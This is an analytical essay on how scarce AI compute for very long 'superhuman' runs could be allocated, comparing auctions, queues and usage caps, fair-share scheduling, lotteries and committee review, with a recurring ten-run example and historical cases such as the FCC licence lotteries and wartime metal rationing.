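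But the reply works only if supply can grow and somebody profits from growing it. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) argues that selling to the highest bidder works well in competitive industries, where a rise in demand soon brings more supply, but that in concentrated industries a rise in demand mostly brings higher prices. The advanced chip industry is very concentrated, and new factories take years to build.

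A provider with no close competitor might also prefer not to expand. With ten runs, it can charge the two companies almost $30m per run and collect nearly $300m. If it added five runs for the ministry and charged everyone the same price, it would have to lower that price to $2m per run, and revenue would fall to $30m. It would earn more by leaving the ministry out, even if the extra runs cost nothing.

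A competitor could break this arrangement by offering the ministry runs at $2m. The provider could also do this itself by charging customers different prices, as drug makers often do when they sell medicines more cheaply in poor countries. It would then keep its income from the two companies and earn up to $10m more from the ministry. This would be profitable only if the provider could stop the ministry from reselling its runs and each extra run cost less than $2m to supply. If a run cost $3m, no seller would supply it to the ministry, although its social benefit would be $80m.

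## Queues and usage caps

A provider that charges less than the clearing price will get more requests than it can run. The simplest way to choose among them is first come, first served, often with a cap on each user's usage. AI companies relied heavily on such caps in 2026. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that the companies seemed to prefer limiting everyone's usage over raising prices. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* points out that raising prices is risky for companies that are competing for users.

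### Why delay explodes near full load

In the simplest queueing model, one server handles requests in order, and both the gaps between arrivals and the work each request needs vary at random. The average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a provider can handle 100 requests a day.

| Arrivals per day | Average time to an answer | Average number of unfinished requests |
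|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 2.4 hours (a tenth of a day) | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 99.9 | 10 days | 999 |

The delay grows so fast because a server cannot save idle time for later. If few requests arrive in the morning, the server sits idle, and those hours don't help when a burst arrives in the afternoon. At 90 arrivals a day, it has a tenth of its time free to work through bursts, but at 99 it has only a hundredth. A provider at 99 could therefore cut the average wait to a tenth by turning away one request in 11. Large data centres handle many requests at once, which keeps waits short until the load is closer to full, but waits then rise just as steeply.

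When requests arrive faster than a service can handle them, the queue keeps growing. If the service can handle 100 requests a day and receives 110, a new request has 1,000 ahead of it after 100 days. An overloaded service may also fail. According to The Decoder, Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April 2026. That means almost 23 hours of outages, compared with about 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually achieve. An overloaded provider therefore needs a rule besides the queue, and most cap each user's usage.

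### The caps of 2026

Anthropic first tried to move demand to quieter hours. From 13 to 28 March 2026, it doubled users' five-hour allowances outside the weekday peak of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). By the formula, moving nine requests from a period with 99 to one with 50 cuts the wait in the busy period to a tenth and lengthens the wait in the quiet period by about a fifth.

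In late March the company also made work done during peak hours use up the five-hour allowance faster, though weekly limits stayed the same. A staff member estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would otherwise have avoided, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan were affected most, while only about 2% of those on the largest Max plan would notice much difference.

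In May, Anthropic ended the peak-hour reduction for its coding tool on both plans and doubled the tool's five-hour limits. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the changes to new capacity, including more than 220,000 Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data centre. The company relaxed the cap within weeks of securing more chips, which is good evidence that the cap was a response to a real shortage.

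The limits on Claude Fable 5 lasted longer. From 20 July, Max subscribers could still use half their allowance on the model, but their total allowance had just fallen by a third when a bonus period ended. Pro subscribers got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay by the token, according to The Decoder. Anthropic now does the same for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Subscribers to the expensive plans can use a share of their allowance on these models, while those on the cheaper plan pay metered prices.

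GitHub went further and paused new sign-ups for the Student, Pro and Pro+ plans of its coding assistant, Copilot. The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups* dates the pause to 20 April. Existing subscribers had token limits for each session and each week. Those who reached the session limit had to wait, while those who reached the weekly limit could often continue with a model that Copilot chose for them. GitHub blamed long-running agents working in parallel, and said that a handful of requests could now cost it more than the price of a subscriber's plan. It began reopening sign-ups on 17 June, with an option to pay for extra use, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

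Several industries commonly turn away new customers while putting existing ones on quotas, according to *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* (1991). This practice protects people who have already built their work around a service. But a newcomer with an urgent and valuable request cannot get access, even if an existing customer is using the capacity for something trivial.

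A large budget doesn't always help either. On 28 June the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply all the compute Meta wanted. According to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), the limits affected several clients, but Meta especially. Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and was moving work to its own model, Muse Spark. The limit reportedly delayed some of Meta's projects (Curry, 2026, *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*). Both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times. Because they also compete with each other, an outsider cannot easily tell whether Google would have given the same share to a customer that was not a rival.

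DeepSeek introduced limits for non-paying users in November. Users in China reported daily caps, a maximum input length, and an end to long conversations, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026).

These caps restrict long tasks the most, and a superhuman run is an extremely long one. If a provider divided ten runs equally among a million subscribers, each would get a hundred-thousandth of a run, which is useless unless subscribers can save or pool their allowances. A cap on runs works better when only a few users want runs and each wants several.

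### Fair-share scheduling

Universities and national laboratories have long had to share computers among researchers who would all like more time. Many use scheduling software called Slurm, which ranks waiting jobs by a score:

priority = a × time waited + b × fair share + c × service tier + d × job size + …

The administrators choose the weights a, b, c and d. The fair-share term is lower for users who have recently used the computer heavily, and use counts for less as it ages. If recorded use halves every month, a group that used 800 hours two months ago counts as having used 200. If b, c and d are zero, the score reduces to first come, first served. The scheduler also runs small jobs in gaps when they would not delay the jobs ahead of them.

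This would suit a shortage that returns with each new system. In the ten-run example, if the trading firm and the drug company got all the runs on the first system, the health ministry and the public applicants would be ahead of them on the second. But the record has to fade slowly. If it halved every month and new systems came a year apart, use of the last system would count for only 1/4,096 as much when the next one arrived, and the firm would start almost level with the ministry again.

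*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a July report on Britain's research computers, compared several scheduling rules. It used records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in the United States, because no British operator could release suitable records in time. Anvil was only about 25% busy in these records, and the average wait was between two and five minutes under every rule. The team then generated an artificial workload with similar jobs but much more competition for the machine.

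| Rule | Average wait | Average slowdown | Gap between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 113 minutes | 4.1 | 102 |
| Priority by job size | 81 minutes | 1.9 | 17 |
| Tuned mix of priorities | 83 minutes | 2.1 | 24 |
| Planner with full information | 84 minutes | 1.8 | 17 |

Slowdown is the time from submitting a job to finishing it, divided by the time it spends running. The last column shows the difference between the highest and lowest average slowdown among accounts. First come, first served did worst on all three measures, probably because one long job can hold up many short ones. But it kept the computer slightly busier than the two priority rules did, at 75.5% against 73.7%.

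A second test gave each of 500 jobs a deadline and a scientific value. The planner, which knew in advance which jobs would arrive, finished them all on time. First come, first served finished 341 on time, and both it and two variants preserved only about two-thirds of the total value. Its average wait was still about half as long as the planner's, because the planner delayed jobs that could wait. A provider that advertises short average waits may therefore be serving users with the most urgent jobs badly.

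Zachariadis and colleagues take this as a reason to try prioritizing valuable jobs, but one of the two variants already did so and finished only 339 jobs on time. Much of the loss may come from not knowing which jobs will arrive later, and scheduling superhuman runs would have the same problem. Each result for a crowded computer comes from a single artificial workload, so the ranking of the rules is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

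### Asking for too much

Users of research computers also ask for more time than they need. They have to state in advance how long a job will run, and the computer may stop the job if it runs over. Reserving extra time reduces that risk, but it usually means a longer wait because longer jobs are harder to fit into the schedule. The operators whom Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed, and the ten people who answered their survey, described overestimation as persistent. The study doesn't measure the size of the overestimates, partly because most records show how much capacity users reserved, not how much they put to good use.

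The length of one user's jobs also affects how long everyone else waits. In one simulation, shortening a fifth of the jobs cut the average wait from 222 minutes to 195, or to 173 if the scheduler kept the original order instead of ranking the jobs again. The simulation changed how long the jobs ran, so it doesn't show what users would gain by padding their estimates. The study modelled padding but did not simulate it.

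DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, discourages hoarding with credits that expire every quarter. It also reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. Zachariadis and colleagues want a record of over-requesting to lower a user's later priority, with gradual penalties, a right of appeal and some leniency for newcomers. Expiring credits, however, give users who have some left in the last week a reason to spend them on anything at all. AI agents would make this easier, since a claimant could always use up the rest of a run by telling them to check their work again.

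### Paying in time

People who stand in line for something free still pay for it with their time. Barzel (1974), in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, developed the theory of how much they pay. Clemson University's *Queuing Lines and Lists*, a set of lecture notes, gives the main result for people whose time is equally valuable:

waiting time = clearing price / value of an hour

Suppose a shop gives away a fixed stock of goods that would have sold for $60 each, and an hour is worth $20 to everyone. The line forms three hours before the shop opens, because a shorter wait would attract more people and a longer one would keep some at home. Each person gives up time worth $60, the same as the sale price, but the shop receives nothing. Someone who values the good at $100 still gains $40. Faster service doesn't shorten the wait, because more people join the line.

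The waste can be even larger. *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1989) studied price controls on gasoline, which were supposed to transfer money from sellers to drivers. It estimated that competition for the cheap fuel used up 116% of the transfer. Drivers lost time in line and bought more on each visit than they otherwise would have, which also had costs.

The same thing could happen in the ten-run example if claimants can win a place in line by spending money, perhaps on faster connections or on staff who do nothing but apply. The ministry would spend up to $2m for each run. The trading firm and the drug company can both outspend it, so they get the same ten runs as in the auction and spend up to $20m in total. The provider receives none of this money, unlike in the auction, so the net benefit falls from $525m to as little as $505m. The loss would be larger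 if the ministry and the public applicants also spent money trying to win.

### When software waits for free

A program can wait in line for months while its owner spends almost no time or money. This avoids the wasted time in Barzel's theory, but it also means no one has a reason to leave the line. The outcome then depends on how the provider decides who came first.

If a queue goes strictly by arrival time, claimants will compete to be fastest. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* applied Barzel's ideas to the races in which settlers claimed land in Oklahoma, using records of more than 73,000 claims. People raced faster where racing was cheaper, which implies that competition used up much of what they stood to gain. Cheap software could have the same effect by lowering the cost of waiting, since claimants could spend the savings on arriving a few milliseconds sooner.

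If nobody can influence the order of arrival, it is effectively random. Each claimant in the ten-run example then has an even chance of being among the first two, who take five runs each, so the expected benefit is $487.5m. The actual benefit could be anything from $75m to $900m. A cap of three runs per claimant would leave the average unchanged but narrow the range, because even the last to arrive would get one run.

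| Rule | Expected benefit | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | $525m | $525m | $525m |
| Places won by spending | $505m | $505m | $505m |
| Random arrival | $487.5m | $75m | $900m |
| Random arrival, at most three runs each | $487.5m | $385m | $575m |

The row for places won by spending assumes that the two winners waste the full $20m. Spending does slightly better than random arrival only because the drug company is rich as well as useful. If the company could afford no more than the public applicants, the trading firm and the ministry would win the places, and the benefit would fall to $425m before subtracting any waste.

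A provider could also keep a waiting list, on which nobody has to stand in line but answers lose value as time passes. The Clemson notes describe a model by the economists Lindsay and Feigenbaum in which people join if

V × e^(−gt) ≥ c

where V is what immediate service is worth to them, t the expected wait, g the rate at which its value fades, and c the cost of joining. The longest wait a person will accept is therefore ln(V/c)/g. Suppose an answer is worth $1m today and joining costs $1,000. A trader whose answer loses half its value every week will join if the wait is under ten weeks. A hospital whose answer fades at 10% a month will accept almost six years.

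If software cuts the cost of joining a queue from $1,000 to $1, claimants will accept longer waits, perhaps twice as long. More people then join for answers they hardly need, and the queue grows until the wait deters enough of them. A small deposit, returned when the claimant uses the run, might keep the queue shorter.

Software might also be more willing to sell its place. *A Market for Time* (2003) describes a field experiment in which people in line could earn up to $10 by letting a stranger cut in. Most agreed, but only a few took the money, partly because they felt it was wrong to profit from a shortage. A firm's agents would probably sell their places if the firm told them to. If the provider allowed such sales, the trading firm and the drug company could buy the places of anyone ahead of them, and the queue would become a market whose revenue went to whoever arrived first.

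### Whether queues treat rich and poor alike

The usual argument for queues is that everyone has the same 24 hours, while incomes differ enormously. An hour in line also costs a highly paid person more in lost earnings. In *Queues, Rations, and Market*, Sah (1987) compared ways of dividing a fixed supply and found that the poor do better with a queue than with an open market, and better still with rations, while the rich do best with the market.

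Barzel was less sure that free goods reach the poor. Richer people lose more by waiting, but they may also want the good more. If demand rises faster with income than it falls with price, they will still take most of the places in line, as the Clemson notes show. This seems likely for superhuman runs, because a company with large laboratories can do much more with an answer than a clinic can.

*Markets, Queues, and Taxes* (Ooghe, 2019) finds that, under its basic assumptions, a government that can tax income should not also use queues, because the time people waste in line outweighs any help the queue gives in redistributing income. Those assumptions include that producers can expand supply at constant cost, that goods have no effects on third parties, and that people differ only in earning ability. None of these holds for the first runs of superhuman systems, so the result is a weak argument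 against queuing for them.

The argument that everyone has equal time is just as weak here, because nobody would spend their own time in line. Speed, technical skill and the number of accounts a claimant can open would matter more, and all three are easier to get with money. Even on publicly funded research computers, Zachariadis and colleagues found that early-career researchers and fields new to large-scale computing face the steepest barriers. A free queue that rewards the best-equipped applicants can be almost as unequal as paid priority tiers, where the inequality is explicit.

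Ooghe does see some promise in a queue meant only for low earners, where the wait deters the rich from pretending to qualify. A provider could copy this with a free queue that delivers answers four months late. The trading firm would stay out, since its strategy would be worthless by then, and the provider would not have to investigate why the firm wanted the runs. But the drug company would join because it loses little by waiting, while the ministry would lose a great deal in an epidemic.

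## Lotteries

A lottery leaves the choice to chance, so claimants gain nothing by being fast or patient. A queue also leaves the choice to chance when nobody can influence the order of arrival. In a simple lottery, every eligible request has the same chance. In a weighted lottery, requests with a stronger case have a better chance. In a screened lottery, reviewers set a merit threshold and the allocator draws lots among the requests that pass it.

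### The draw in the ten-run example

In a simple lottery among the 20 requests, each has a one-half chance of getting one of the ten runs, so the expected benefit is $487.5m, the same as with random arrival in a queue.

The risk around that average depends on whether the provider draws claimants or individual requests. If it draws two of the four claimants and gives them five runs each, the benefit has a standard deviation of about $242m, and the health ministry has an even chance of getting nothing. If it draws ten requests, the standard deviation is $96m and the ministry's chance of getting nothing is less than 2%.

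Drawing requests individually would be a mistake if each claimant needed all five runs to answer its question. A given claimant would win all five less than 2% of the time, so the expected benefit would be only about $16m. A draw between claimants would still average $487.5m. The prize should therefore be the smallest amount of compute that is useful by itself.

### Why leave the choice to chance

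In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asks when fairness requires a random choice and argues that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, Broome holds that giving each an equal chance of receiving it partly satisfies both claims, whereas giving it directly to one person does nothing for the other's claim.

Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, also treats an equal chance as a substitute for the equal share that nobody can have. Saunders prefers a lottery to an auction because a lottery excludes unjust influences, which in the ten-run example would include the trading firm's wealth. People don't always see lotteries as fair, though. There was a public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, used one to allocate school places.

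The political theorist Peter Stone supports lotteries for a different reason, that they keep bad reasons out of the choice. For example, if Google had held a public draw among its customers, with no way to repeat it until it liked the result, this would have removed any suspicion that it limited Meta's use of Gemini because the two are rivals. But a draw also excludes good reasons, so it is most useful when the allocator has few good reasons to go on or cannot be trusted to use them.

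The two arguments can lead to different lotteries. If the ministry's claim is stronger than the trading firm's, Broome's argument supports giving the ministry a better chance. Stone's argument could still support equal chances if the people setting the odds would favor their friends.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) argues for randomness when a machine-learning model ranks claimants. According to MIT's summary of the research, always choosing the top-ranked claimant can repeat a model's mistake. The researchers suggest a weighted lottery, with more randomness where the model is less certain. A provider that used an AI system to rank requests for runs would have the same problem, since one error about the ministry could exclude it every time.

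### Differences in need and benefit

A simple lottery gives the trading firm the same chance as the ministry, although the ministry's runs are worth 16 times as much to society. The lottery produces $412.5m less value on average than the best division of the ten runs.

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. Tossing a coin would be the only fair procedure, but Broome thinks one should save the five because the greater good overrides fairness in this case.

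Screening applicants and weighting the lottery each recover part of the loss. Excluding the trading firm raises the expected benefit to $633m. Weighting the lottery by the earlier ratings of the claims raises it to $645m, with chances ranging from 80% for each of the ministry's requests to 20% for each of the trading firm's. Dividing the runs in the same proportions gives the same totals.

A screen can be useful even when the reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly reject the ministry and pass only the drug company and the public applicants, the benefit is $550m, still more than the simple lottery's average. But if they pass only the trading firm and the public applicants, the benefit falls to $75m, so a screen run by careless or corrupt reviewers could be worse than no screen.

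### Dividing the compute instead

Unlike a kidney, compute can be divided, so a provider could give everyone a small equal share instead of giving a few people large shares by lottery. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that any fairness a lottery adds should count only after the fairness of what people actually receive. This view seems to favour equal shares even when they are too small to be useful, which is a reason not to allocate compute on fairness alone.

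Suppose that n claimants each want one run and only one run exists. Equal shares do more good than a draw if

V(1/n) > V(1) / n

where V(s) is the value to a claimant of a share s of a run. With ten claimants, a tenth of a run has to be worth more than a tenth of what a full run is worth.

Many tasks probably meet this condition. In Anthropic's tests on web-research questions, the cheaper arrangement got 96% as many correct answers as the expensive one, at 46% of the cost. The condition fails when a question is worth asking only with a full run. For example, a tenth of the work on a mathematical proof may leave the claimant with no proof. If all ten claimants have questions like that, equal shares produce no answers and a lottery produces one. The claimants might then agree to pool their shares and draw lots for them. Lotteries therefore suit the longest superhuman runs much better than everyday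 use.

### Lotteries for mobile-phone licences

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to allot access to AI by lottery. The nearest is probably Tech Policy Press' *To avoid a tokenocracy ensure popular access to AI systems*, which proposes that the US government fund a monthly allowance of tokens that people could spend on any certified model. That plan involves no draw, so the evidence has to come from lotteries for other goods.

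In the 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave away licences to run mobile-phone networks. It first held hearings to compare applicants, but soon had too many applications to handle. Gregson reports in *Cellular licenses* that the FCC received more than 550 applications for the markets ranked 61st to 90th. For the next 30 markets, the first in which applicants knew a lottery would decide, it received more than 5,100. One round in 1986 attracted more than 37,000.

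Between 1984 and 1989 the FCC assigned 1,408 licences by lottery, according to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1998). Each citizen could enter once per market, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, about 280 per licence. Applicants had to show that they had the money and skill to build a network, but firms known as application mills produced the paperwork for them. Hazlett estimates the wasteful spending at $500m to $1bn, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

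Many winners did not intend to build anything. Gregson mentions a plumber, an accountant and a welder. In a television interview transcribed by Catalyst House, the economist Jerry Hausman said that a dentist won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it a week later for $40m.

Kwerel and Williams, who then worked for the FCC, argue in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* that if winners can resell licences, the way a government first assigns them has little effect on who ends up owning them. In the ten-run example, the trading firm and the drug company would then buy any runs that the ministry and the public applicants won. The social benefit would be $525m, as in the auction, but much of the money would go to the lottery winners. At $10m a run, the ministry would receive $25m on average, which the provider could give it without holding a lottery.

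The licence lotteries were also slow. According to the FCC, hearings took an average of 720 days, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. A shortage of runs on a new system could end in less than 412 days. Kwerel and Williams blame the delay on the number of applicants and the time spent checking the qualifications of those drawn. RCR Wireless describes one case in which the FCC's draw produced no qualified winners and the licences went unassigned for years. A provider could avoid this by ranking all claimants in the first draw, so that if one proved unqualified it could move straight to the next.

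### Oregon's health-insurance lottery

In January 2008 Oregon had room for 10,000 more adults in part of Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people with low incomes. About 90,000 signed up, and the state drew roughly 30,000 names between March and September, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*. The state had considered first come, first served, but worried that it would disadvantage people who could not quickly get the information or sign up.

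Oregon asked for little information at sign-up and checked eligibility only after the draw. About 60% of the people it selected returned an application, and about half of those applicants were ineligible, mostly because their income was too high. The state therefore had to draw about three names for each place. A win also covered the whole household, so a household with several names on the list had a better chance than a person living alone.

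Chance alone determined who could apply, so researchers could attribute differences between winners and losers to the lottery. NBER reports that in the first one to two years, Medicaid increased health care use, reduced financial strain and depression, and had no statistically significant effect on physical health or employment. According to the American Society of Health Economists, the state offered Medicaid to the people who had lost after two years.

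A lottery could help a provider estimate the social benefit of runs, which the ten-run example lists but no real allocator can observe. The provider could follow both winners and losers, compare them to estimate how much a run helped, and use the results to set weights for the next draw. Auctions and committees don't allow such a clean comparison, because the claimants they choose already differ from those they reject.

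But ten runs would be far too few. As a rule of thumb, a comparison needs about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. In Oregon, insurance raised people's ratings of their own health by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 400 winners and 400 losers. The benefits of runs could be even harder to estimate, since a few discoveries might account for most of the total. A provider could probably learn something from thousands of shorter investigations, but much less from the first few long ones.

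### Lotteries for research grants

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has been trialling a screened lottery for its small grants since 2022. Its fellows judge whether each application is good enough, and the Academy draws lots among those that pass. In April 2025 it extended the trial to 2028 (British Academy, *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025).

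About 60% of applications passed the threshold in each round. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If the usual 60% passed the threshold, each applicant in the draw had about a one-in-three chance of an award.

The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% before the change to 17% afterwards, mostly because their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. The odds for each applicant improved only slightly, as the group's share of awards rose from 85% to 89% of its share of applications. A fair draw cannot favour any group, so the remaining gap probably arose at the threshold or by chance. A screened lottery can therefore still be biased if the reviewers who set the threshold are biased.

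The number of applicants grew by about 70%, compared with a ninefold increase when the FCC switched to lotteries. The Academy's grants are worth at most £10,000 and pay for a particular project, so winners cannot resell them at a large profit. A lottery for runs would attract fewer speculators if it likewise tied each run to a question submitted with the entry, although a run would still be worth much more than £10,000.

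Supporters say the draw has also reduced the burden on reviewers, although they still have to assess every application against the threshold, and the number of applications has about doubled since before the trial. The Academy's chief executive said rejected applicants accept the result more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

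It is too early to tell whether the research itself is better or worse. Grants last up to two years, and in April 2025 the Academy did not yet have enough data for a comprehensive analysis. Some other funders reduce the risk to quality by funding the best applications outright, rejecting the weakest and drawing lots only among those in between.

### When one claimant files many entries

Suppose the trading firm still wants only five runs but files 100 entries under false names, while the other three claimants file 15 between them. If the provider draws ten of the 115 entries, the firm wins an average of 8.7 runs.

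If the provider discovers the firm's identity in time to limit it to five runs, the firm will almost always get all five, and each of the other requests will have a one-third chance at the rest. If nobody notices, the firm may leave its surplus runs unused or sell them to the drug company.

| Design | Trading firm | Drug company | Ministry | Public applicants | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
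| Simple lottery, honest entries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | $487.5m |
| 100 entries, firm limited to five runs | 5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | $342m |
| 100 entries, surplus unused | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $108m |
| 100 entries, surplus sold | 5 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $477m |

The table gives the average number of runs each claimant uses. With resale, the total is nearly as high as in the honest lottery, so a provider that looked only at the total might miss the problem. But the ministry's share has fallen by more than four-fifths, and the firm has collected up to $111m for runs it never needed. If all four claimants filed 100 entries, they would be back to 2.5 runs each and would have wasted the effort of filing the extra entries.

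Software makes this kind of cheating cheap. If anyone may enter and each entry costs c, entering remains worthwhile on average until the number of entries reaches

N = V / c

where V is the value of the prize. At $2,500 an entry, a $40m licence could attract 16,000 entries. At $1 an entry, a run worth $50m could attract 50 million. An entry fee would reduce the number, but a fee high enough to deter the trading firm would also exclude the ministry.

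Identity checks could limit each person to one entry, but they would reduce privacy. Claimants would have to show an official document or submit to something like a face scan, and people without documents could not enter. The provider would then hold a list linking names to questions, which might reveal an illness, a lawsuit or an unpublished invention.

A provider could collect personal information from fewer people by checking only the entrants it draws, as Oregon did. An independent body could also check identities and give each person one anonymous entry code, so that the provider would see what people asked but not their names. A cryptographic method called a blind signature can stop the body and the provider from matching names to codes even if they compare records. But a provider that restricts access for safety reasons may need to know who is asking, in which case the codes would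 not hide users' identities from it.

Checks work less well against organisations. The trading firm could register 100 subsidiaries, or pay 100 real people to enter for it. Gregson describes a similar tactic in the licence lotteries, where coalitions, some with hundreds of members, agreed in advance to share ownership of any licence one of them won. Banning resale and requiring a question with each entry would make such arrangements less useful, although software could easily reword the same question 100 times.

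### Repeated draws

A provider that held a new lottery for each system would also have to decide whether past results should count. With an independent one-half chance each time, a claimant who wanted a single run would have a one-in-16 chance of losing four times in a row. If winners had to sit out the next draw, and the claimants and number of runs stayed the same, everyone would get a run within two draws. In experiments, people have strongly preferred excluding earlier winners.

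*Design of Lotteries and Waitlists*, a study of how to allocate housing, describes another option, in which everyone receives one ticket per round and may save it for later. Suppose a ministry and three other claimants compete for one run on each new system. If the ministry saves its first ticket and the others use theirs, it can enter two of the five tickets in the second draw, which raises its chance from 25% to 40%. It can wait for the system it needs most without paying more than anyone else. Saved tickets would also make false identities more valuable, because each identity could save up tickets as new systems appeared.

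## Allocation by officials and committees

Officials who read the requests in the ten-run example can favour the health ministry over the trading firm, which a lottery cannot do. If they judge perfectly, they give five runs each to the drug company and the ministry, for a benefit of $900m. If they favour the trading firm and the public applicants instead, the benefit is $75m. These are the highest and lowest totals that ten runs can produce. A queue with random arrivals has the same range, but the officials' result depends on who decides and how, rather than on luck.

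A careful allocator would first publish its criteria, such as expected benefit, urgency or national security. Reviewers would score each request, a smaller group would compare the scores and decide, and rejected applicants could appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.

A legislature can decide whether medicine comes before defence, but it can't read hundreds of applications. A ministry can read them, and its minister answers to voters, but only those in its own country. A company board can decide within days but answers mainly to shareholders. Expert panels understand the requests best, but people who know a field well enough to judge a proposal often compete with the applicant.

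Appeals are awkward when supply is fixed, because a claimant who wins needs a run that the allocator has already given to someone else. The allocator could hold back one run in ten until all appeals are over, which would delay whoever gets those runs. It could also put successful appellants first in the next round, but that might be too late for a ministry facing an epidemic.

### Merit review for supercomputers

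The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme uses committees to allocate up to 60% of the time on the department's largest supercomputers, and researchers from any country can apply. According to INCITE's call for proposals, panels of outside experts judge the merit of the research, the method and the team, and whether the amount of time requested is reasonable. Staff at the computing centres separately check whether the project can use the machine effectively. A committee of managers then selects projects, mainly on potential impact.

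INCITE (2025) announced that the committee had accepted 75 of 143 proposals for 2026. Applicants had asked for more than 141 million node-hours, where a node is one of the linked computers that make up the machine. The acceptance rate of over 50% seems high for such a scarce resource, probably because applicants have to show that they need a machine this large and can use it well. Preparing this evidence probably discourages speculative entries like those that flooded the mobile-phone licence lotteries, but it also discourages people without technical staff.

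Multi-year projects face an annual progress review. The department's second programme takes back a percentage of unused hours on 1 November and 1 March and gives them to other projects, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

A provider could apply the same idea within a run, by releasing a tenth of the compute at first and the rest only if the early findings look promising. If half of all investigations stopped at that point, each would use 0.55 of a run on average, and ten runs' worth of compute would be enough for 18 investigations. The early findings would also help the provider judge what an investigation is worth, which nobody knows before it begins, although some of the best ideas might look hopeless after a tenth of the work.

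### Telescope time and anonymous review

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which allocates time on the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes, has to reject far more applicants. For Webb's fifth year of observations, it received 2,568 general proposals requesting 99,782 hours, about 12 times the hours available, according to STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (2026). STScI (2026) announced in March that its director had approved 225 of them, for 8,009 hours, on the advice of its review committee. A later call drew requests for 138,460 hours, 18 times the supply, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*.

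Nearly 550 volunteers reviewed the proposals for Webb's fifth year, according to STScI's *Researchers Submit Record Number of Ambitious Proposals for Webb's Fifth Year*. If each proposal had six readers, about the average for Hubble, each volunteer would have read 31. With so many proposals for each place, some of the rejected ones were probably as good as some of the winners, and a reviewer's opinion of the applicant could easily decide which were chosen.

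Records of applications for time on the Hubble Space Telescope suggest gender bias in how it was allocated. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, examined 15,545 applications over 16 rounds. The success rate was 23% for proposals led by men and 19% for those led by women. For the last five rounds, the Space Telescope Science Institute hid applicants' identities in stages. It took the lead researcher's name off the front page, then reduced first names to initials, then listed the whole team alphabetically. In the final round it removed all names and told applicants to write so that reviewers could not guess who they were.

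The gap between men and women, adjusted for the overall success rate in each round, shrank from about five percentage points to about two. Male reviewers rated women's proposals slightly lower than men's in the last round before the changes, but not in the three later rounds for which Johnson and Kirk had individual scores.

This is fairly good evidence that knowing who had applied affected the scores. It is weaker evidence about complete anonymity, which applied in only one round. Other things may also have changed over the same years. *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021) reported that NASA and other agencies nevertheless adopted the method.

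Reviewers couldn't favour the developer's biggest customer if they didn't know which request for a run was the customer's, but removing names may not hide who made a request. A disease-control plan for one country, for example, would identify the ministry that wanted it. Reviewers also have good reason to consider a team's qualifications, as INCITE's panels do. A provider could have reviewers score the questions without names, then check whether the highest-ranked applicants can use the answers.

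### Steel, copper and aluminium in wartime

During the Second World War, the US government had to divide scarce metals among agencies that each thought their own work was the most urgent. At first, officials ranked contracts by priority. Giving a contract the top rating, A-1, protected an official from blame for any delay, so officials tended to give it to everything, and contractors passed the rating on to their suppliers. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how this "priorities inflation" led the government to split A-1 into ten grades and later to add ratings above it.

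The Controlled Materials Plan, which the government announced in November 1942, allocated metals by quantity instead of by rank. Seven agencies, including the army, the navy and an office for civilian supplies, estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed. The War Production Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount. The agencies divided this among their contractors, who passed shares on to subcontractors using numbers that worked as ration tickets. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

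Under the old system, an official lost nothing by calling every contract urgent. An agency with a fixed amount of steel had to choose among its own projects, which gave it a reason to rank them honestly.

Each agency still had a reason to exaggerate its total needs. In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply, and the board granted about 85% of what they requested. In the previous quarter they had passed on to contractors only 93% of the steel they received, which suggests that they had not needed it all.

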